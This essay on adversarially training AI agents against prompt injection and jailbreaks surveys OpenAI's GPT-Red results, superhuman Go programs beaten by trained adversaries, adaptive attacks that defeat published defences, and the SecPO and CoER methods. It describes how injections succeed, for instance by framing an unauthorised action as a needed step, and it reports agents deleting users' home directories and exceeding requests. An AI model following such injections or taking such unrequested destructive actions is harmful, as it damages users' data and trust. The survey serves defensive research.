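GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn attacks and content-policy jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection. GPT-5.6's results follow a similar pattern. It resisted prompt injection much better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against multi-turn jailbreaks. Other differences between the models could also explain this pattern, but the jailbreak result gives no reason to think that practice with prompt injections strengthened resistance to jailbreaks.

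Learning to resist attackers also did not prevent accidents. An agent can learn to distrust instructions planted in a file without learning to check its own commands. One of the goals OpenAI gave GPT-Red was to make an agent delete a directory, so the training scenarios included attackers attempting this. GPT-5.6 still deleted users' home directories by mistake in the incidents described at the start. In OpenAI's tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for, although this was still uncommon.

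### Results for the next model

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections in the GPT-Red tests rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction in the rate of successful attacks. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. OpenAI also dropped two older sets of fixed prompt injections because recent models resisted nearly all of them.

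Astra also did better than earlier models on jailbreaks, including those that develop over several turns. In the tests with fixed prompts, half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. The multi-turn attackers were also absent from training and quite different from those Astra had trained against. This partly addresses the problem of using the same generator for training and testing, although OpenAI built all these attackers itself.

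OpenAI expects the process to reinforce itself, because more robust models provide better training for the next generator, which then helps make the next model more robust. But as target agents improve, the generator has fewer successes to learn from. The table shows how often an episode with 100 practice attempts would contain at least one success if the attempts were independent.

| Success rate per attempt | Episodes with at least one success |
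|---|---|
| 3.77% (indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol) | 98% |
| 0.21% (indirect attacks on Astra) | 19% |
| 0.01% (direct attacks on Astra) | 1% |

A more capable starting model, harder scenarios or feedback from token probabilities could make up for this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions new rounds of testing on Astra with the company's latest internal attackers, so OpenAI hasn't relied only on the generator it described in July.

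A resistance rate of 99.99% may mean that few weaknesses remain, or that GPT-Red has stopped finding them. Testing with attacks from outside the company can help distinguish between these explanations. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions, and estimated that 15 attempts would produce at least one success in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

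## Does the training protect against failures the generator did not find?

An agent that rarely fails against its training generator may still fail in scenarios that the generator seldom or never produces. Suppose the agent fails in a share ε of the generator's scenarios, and one kind of scenario makes up a share s of them. Even if all the failures come from that kind,

failure rate in that kind of scenario ≤ ε ÷ s

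If ε is 0.1%, the agent can fail at most 1% of the time in a kind of scenario that makes up a tenth of the generator's output. But it could fail every time in a kind that makes up 0.05% of the output, or in one that the generator never writes. Self-RedTeam proves that its target agent is safe on every prompt at equilibrium, but the proof avoids this limit only by assuming that the generator can switch to any prompt that makes the agent fail.

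The training protects against failures the generator did not find only if the agent applies what it learned from the generator's scenarios to others. To measure this generalization, researchers have to test the agent on scenarios it didn't train on.

### Four tests of generalization

| Source of the test scenarios | What a low failure rate suggests |
|---|---|
| The same generator, but scenarios held out of training | The agent hasn't just memorised its training scenarios |
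| A new domain, such as coding after training on email | The agent's resistance isn't tied to one kind of task |
| A generator trained afresh against the finished agent | A new search doesn't easily find weaknesses that the old generator missed |
| Skilled people who can adapt to the agent | Human ingenuity doesn't easily find them either |

Each test is usually harder to pass than the one above it, and some agents fail even the easiest. The final generator that Wang and colleagues trained for AgentSafeEvo still made the final agent fail about half the time. GPT-5.6's results on held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks belong in the first two rows, and its perfect score on old human attacks doesn't count as a result on the last test.

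A new generator's settings also have to suit the agent it attacks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared 432 attackers, each trained with different settings, on six reinforcement-learning agents with different defences. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were mostly not the best against another. If a single new generator finds no failures, its settings may be the reason.

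### New adversaries in Go

The board game Go provides the clearest test with newly trained generators. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned a "cyclic" attack, in which it captures a ring of stones that KataGo has failed to protect. It won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo but lost to amateur players.

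Go should be a good setting for fixing such a weakness. KataGo plays far better than any person, its opponent can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. People can also teach a beginner to defend against the cyclic attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of training games from hand-made positions containing the attack. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that most language models use.

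All three defences failed against adversaries trained on the finished program. The table also shows how far the program searched before each move, measured in "visits" to possible positions. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
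| Nine rounds of repeated training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of repeated training | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat every earlier adversary, so it had kept the defenses it learned in earlier rounds. The adversary that won 81% of games started from an early version of the original adversary and had never played against KataGo's intermediate versions. Its training used less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo's.

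Its drop to 4% at 4,096 visits shows that the repeated training helped. But deeper search didn't make the program safe. The last adversary from the nine rounds, which trained for longer than its predecessors, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

All but one of the reliable new attacks were versions of the cyclic attack, with a different size of ring or different stones inside it. The exception got KataGo to give away two stones. A person who can handle one version of the cyclic attack can handle the others about as easily, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. So a generator can find the right weakness, and the agent can still fail to learn a general defense after nine rounds of training on it.

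Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needed little computing power to learn to resist any one fixed attack, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Producing that collection would be difficult, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

These results are from 2024, and no published retest in Go with new adversaries seems to have overturned them. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining a transformer with KataGo's usual design was much harder for a cyclic adversary to beat, but that adversary was an existing one. In competitive Pokémon, *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained a new opponent against each of its four strongest agents, and every opponent reached a win rate of about 100%.

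### When attackers adapt to a language model's defences

Language models have a much larger range of possible inputs than Go programs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated search. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, which raised success rates above 90% for most of the defences.

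The 12 defences were of four types. This table gives one example of each.

| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| Training on attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON, which runs the agent a second time on a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

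Only 2% of the fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in the same set of agent tasks. A developer who relied on that figure would have badly overestimated Meta-SecAlign's protection.

These results are weaker evidence against co-training than they first appear, because the three trained defences had learned from attacks that the developers prepared in advance or found with fairly weak searches. Nasr and colleagues say that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised during training, and then only against the kinds of attack included. That matches the Go results, where KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it trained against but not close variants of them.

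Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who tested only with the automated search would have missed nearly a third of the failures in that set. The comparison doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search, because hundreds of people can try many more ideas. People aren't always the harder test either, since GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than the human attackers it was compared with.

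### SecPO: training on attacks found by search

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) set out to improve on Meta-SecAlign. For each training example, the generator, a prompted language model, writes eight injections. A judge scores how well they work on the current version of the target agent, and the generator uses this feedback to write eight more. After 30 rounds (240 injections), the researchers train the target on the best one. The generator adapts to the target through the feedback, but its weights don't change.

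They also changed what the target trains toward. Meta-SecAlign uses DPO, which keeps the model close to its original version to preserve its abilities. Since the original version obeys injections, staying close to it on an attacked input also preserves some of the vulnerability. Chen and colleagues reason that an ideal model would ignore the injection and otherwise behave as before, which means that

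ideal response to the input with the injection = original model's response to the input without it

The training program creates each attacked input by adding an injection to a clean one, so it has both versions. SecPO therefore uses the original model's behaviour on the clean input as the reference. Compared with DPO, this gives more weight to examples where the injection strongly changed what the original model was likely to write.

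The next table shows results for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. An attack counts as successful if any of the allowed attempts works.

| Test | Attempts | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, general instructions | 800 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, general instructions | 800 | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Generator newly trained against each finished model | 10 | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search, agent tasks from AgentDojo | 800 | 78.8% | 8.8% |

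None of these attack methods had appeared in training. SecPO also did well in new domains. The training examples were ordinary text instructions, but the model became more resistant when using tools, and injections hidden in images failed in 1,600 attempts per case. The model's performance on harmless tasks stayed about the same.

The test with the newly trained generator is the closest match to the Go experiments, and the defence held up much better than it did in those. The test was fairly small, though, because the generator had 4 billion parameters, trained on 100 examples and had only ten attempts per case. It still broke Meta-SecAlign almost every time, but a larger generator with more training might find attacks that it missed.

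The generated attacks accounted for only part of the improvement. The Qwen model trained on stored injections that the search had found against a smaller Llama model. Training on these with the usual DPO objective lowered the success rate of genetic search from 93.7% to 60.9%, and changing the reference lowered it further, to 13.3%. The Llama model trained on injections aimed at its current version, and the generated attacks accounted for most of its reduction. They lowered the rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and changing the reference then lowered it to 12.3%.

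Chen and colleagues found that many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice the attack.

### CoER: co-training followed by demonstrations

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator that can inject text several times during one task and adjust each injection to what the target agent has just done. It trained the generator and the target agent together, keeping earlier versions of both as opponents. It then used saved generators to attack two stronger language models, and trained the target agent to imitate the cases in which those models completed the task safely.

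| Attacker | Target before training | After co-training | After demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved generator from co-training | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4, with new kinds of goals | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

The demonstrations almost eliminated the agent's failures against the saved generator but barely reduced its failures against GPT-5.4, a model that had no part in the training. The two tests also differ in their tasks and goals, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 0.2% figure from the saved generator is a poor guide to how the agent would do against a different attacker. The demonstrations did make the agent more useful, raising the share of tasks it completed safely under GPT-5.4's attacks from 70.4% to 77.1%.

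Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished agent and continued training a co-trained generator against it. The generator's success rate started at 0.36% and peaked at 0.59%. This is weaker evidence than training a new generator from scratch would give, because the co-trained one had few successes to learn from and may have kept producing similar scenarios.

The main results for SecPO and CoER all come from automated or prewritten attacks, so it is unknown how well either defence would work against skilled human attackers who can adapt.

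### Many attempts, and what they cost

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so repeating one attack usually helps less than this calculation suggests, but switching between different attackers can help more. Zhang and colleagues tested CoER with two attempts from each of four saved generators. The first attempt succeeded in 0.25% of cases, which would give about 2% over eight independent attempts. The actual figure was 4.97%, probably because the generators had different strengths.

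A defence can still be useful if it makes attacks more expensive. Among successful attacks on AgentDojo tasks, SecPO raised the average number of attempts from 109 to 227 and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages exclude failed searches. With SecPO, the search succeeded in seven of 80 cases. If it used all 800 attempts on each of the other 73, it needed about 8,600 attempts per success, compared with roughly 300 without SecPO.

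An increase that large could deter someone sending the same scam to thousands of agents for a small return. It also gives the developer more chances to notice failed attempts and block the sender, unless the attacker practises on a private copy of the model.

But an attack may still be cheap compared with what the attacker could steal. Chen and colleagues released a version of the search that uses less expensive models and can make all 64,000 attempts on the 80 cases for under $200. If it worked as well as the original, 8,600 attempts would cost less than $30. An attacker who finds an injection that works on many users' agents would have to pay that only once. How much protection a higher cost provides therefore depends on what the agent can access, and a $30 cost would provide little if the agent can access a company's bank account.

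### Does resistance to attacks prevent accidents?

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to manipulate it, as when GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Training on hostile text might reduce such accidents if the agent learns to check whether the user authorised an action before taking it. That habit would help whether an injection presents a deletion as necessary or the agent mistakenly decides that it is.

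The agent might learn only to ignore instructions in files and web pages, which wouldn't help when a folder has a misleading name.

There is reason to doubt that SecPO's protection carries over to other failures, because the ideal model under its objective behaves exactly like the original whenever there is no injection. If the original would delete the wrong folder after an ordinary request, so would the ideal model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't specifically address the model's existing errors, including incorrect use of tools.

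None of SecPO, CoER and *GPT-Red* reports a test of whether training on attacks reduces unprompted unsafe actions. AgentSafeEvo, by Wang and colleagues, may come closest, because one of its benchmarks covers unsafe behaviour in a wide range of settings. But its main score doesn't separate accidents from attacks, and its training included both benign and hostile tasks.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same agent, one on generated attacks and the other on the same number of ordinary tasks. Both would then handle requests like those AutoElicit produces, where an ordinary but ambiguous instruction can lead to harm. If the copy trained on attacks caused less damage while completing as many tasks, its resistance to hostile text would have carried over to ambiguous requests.
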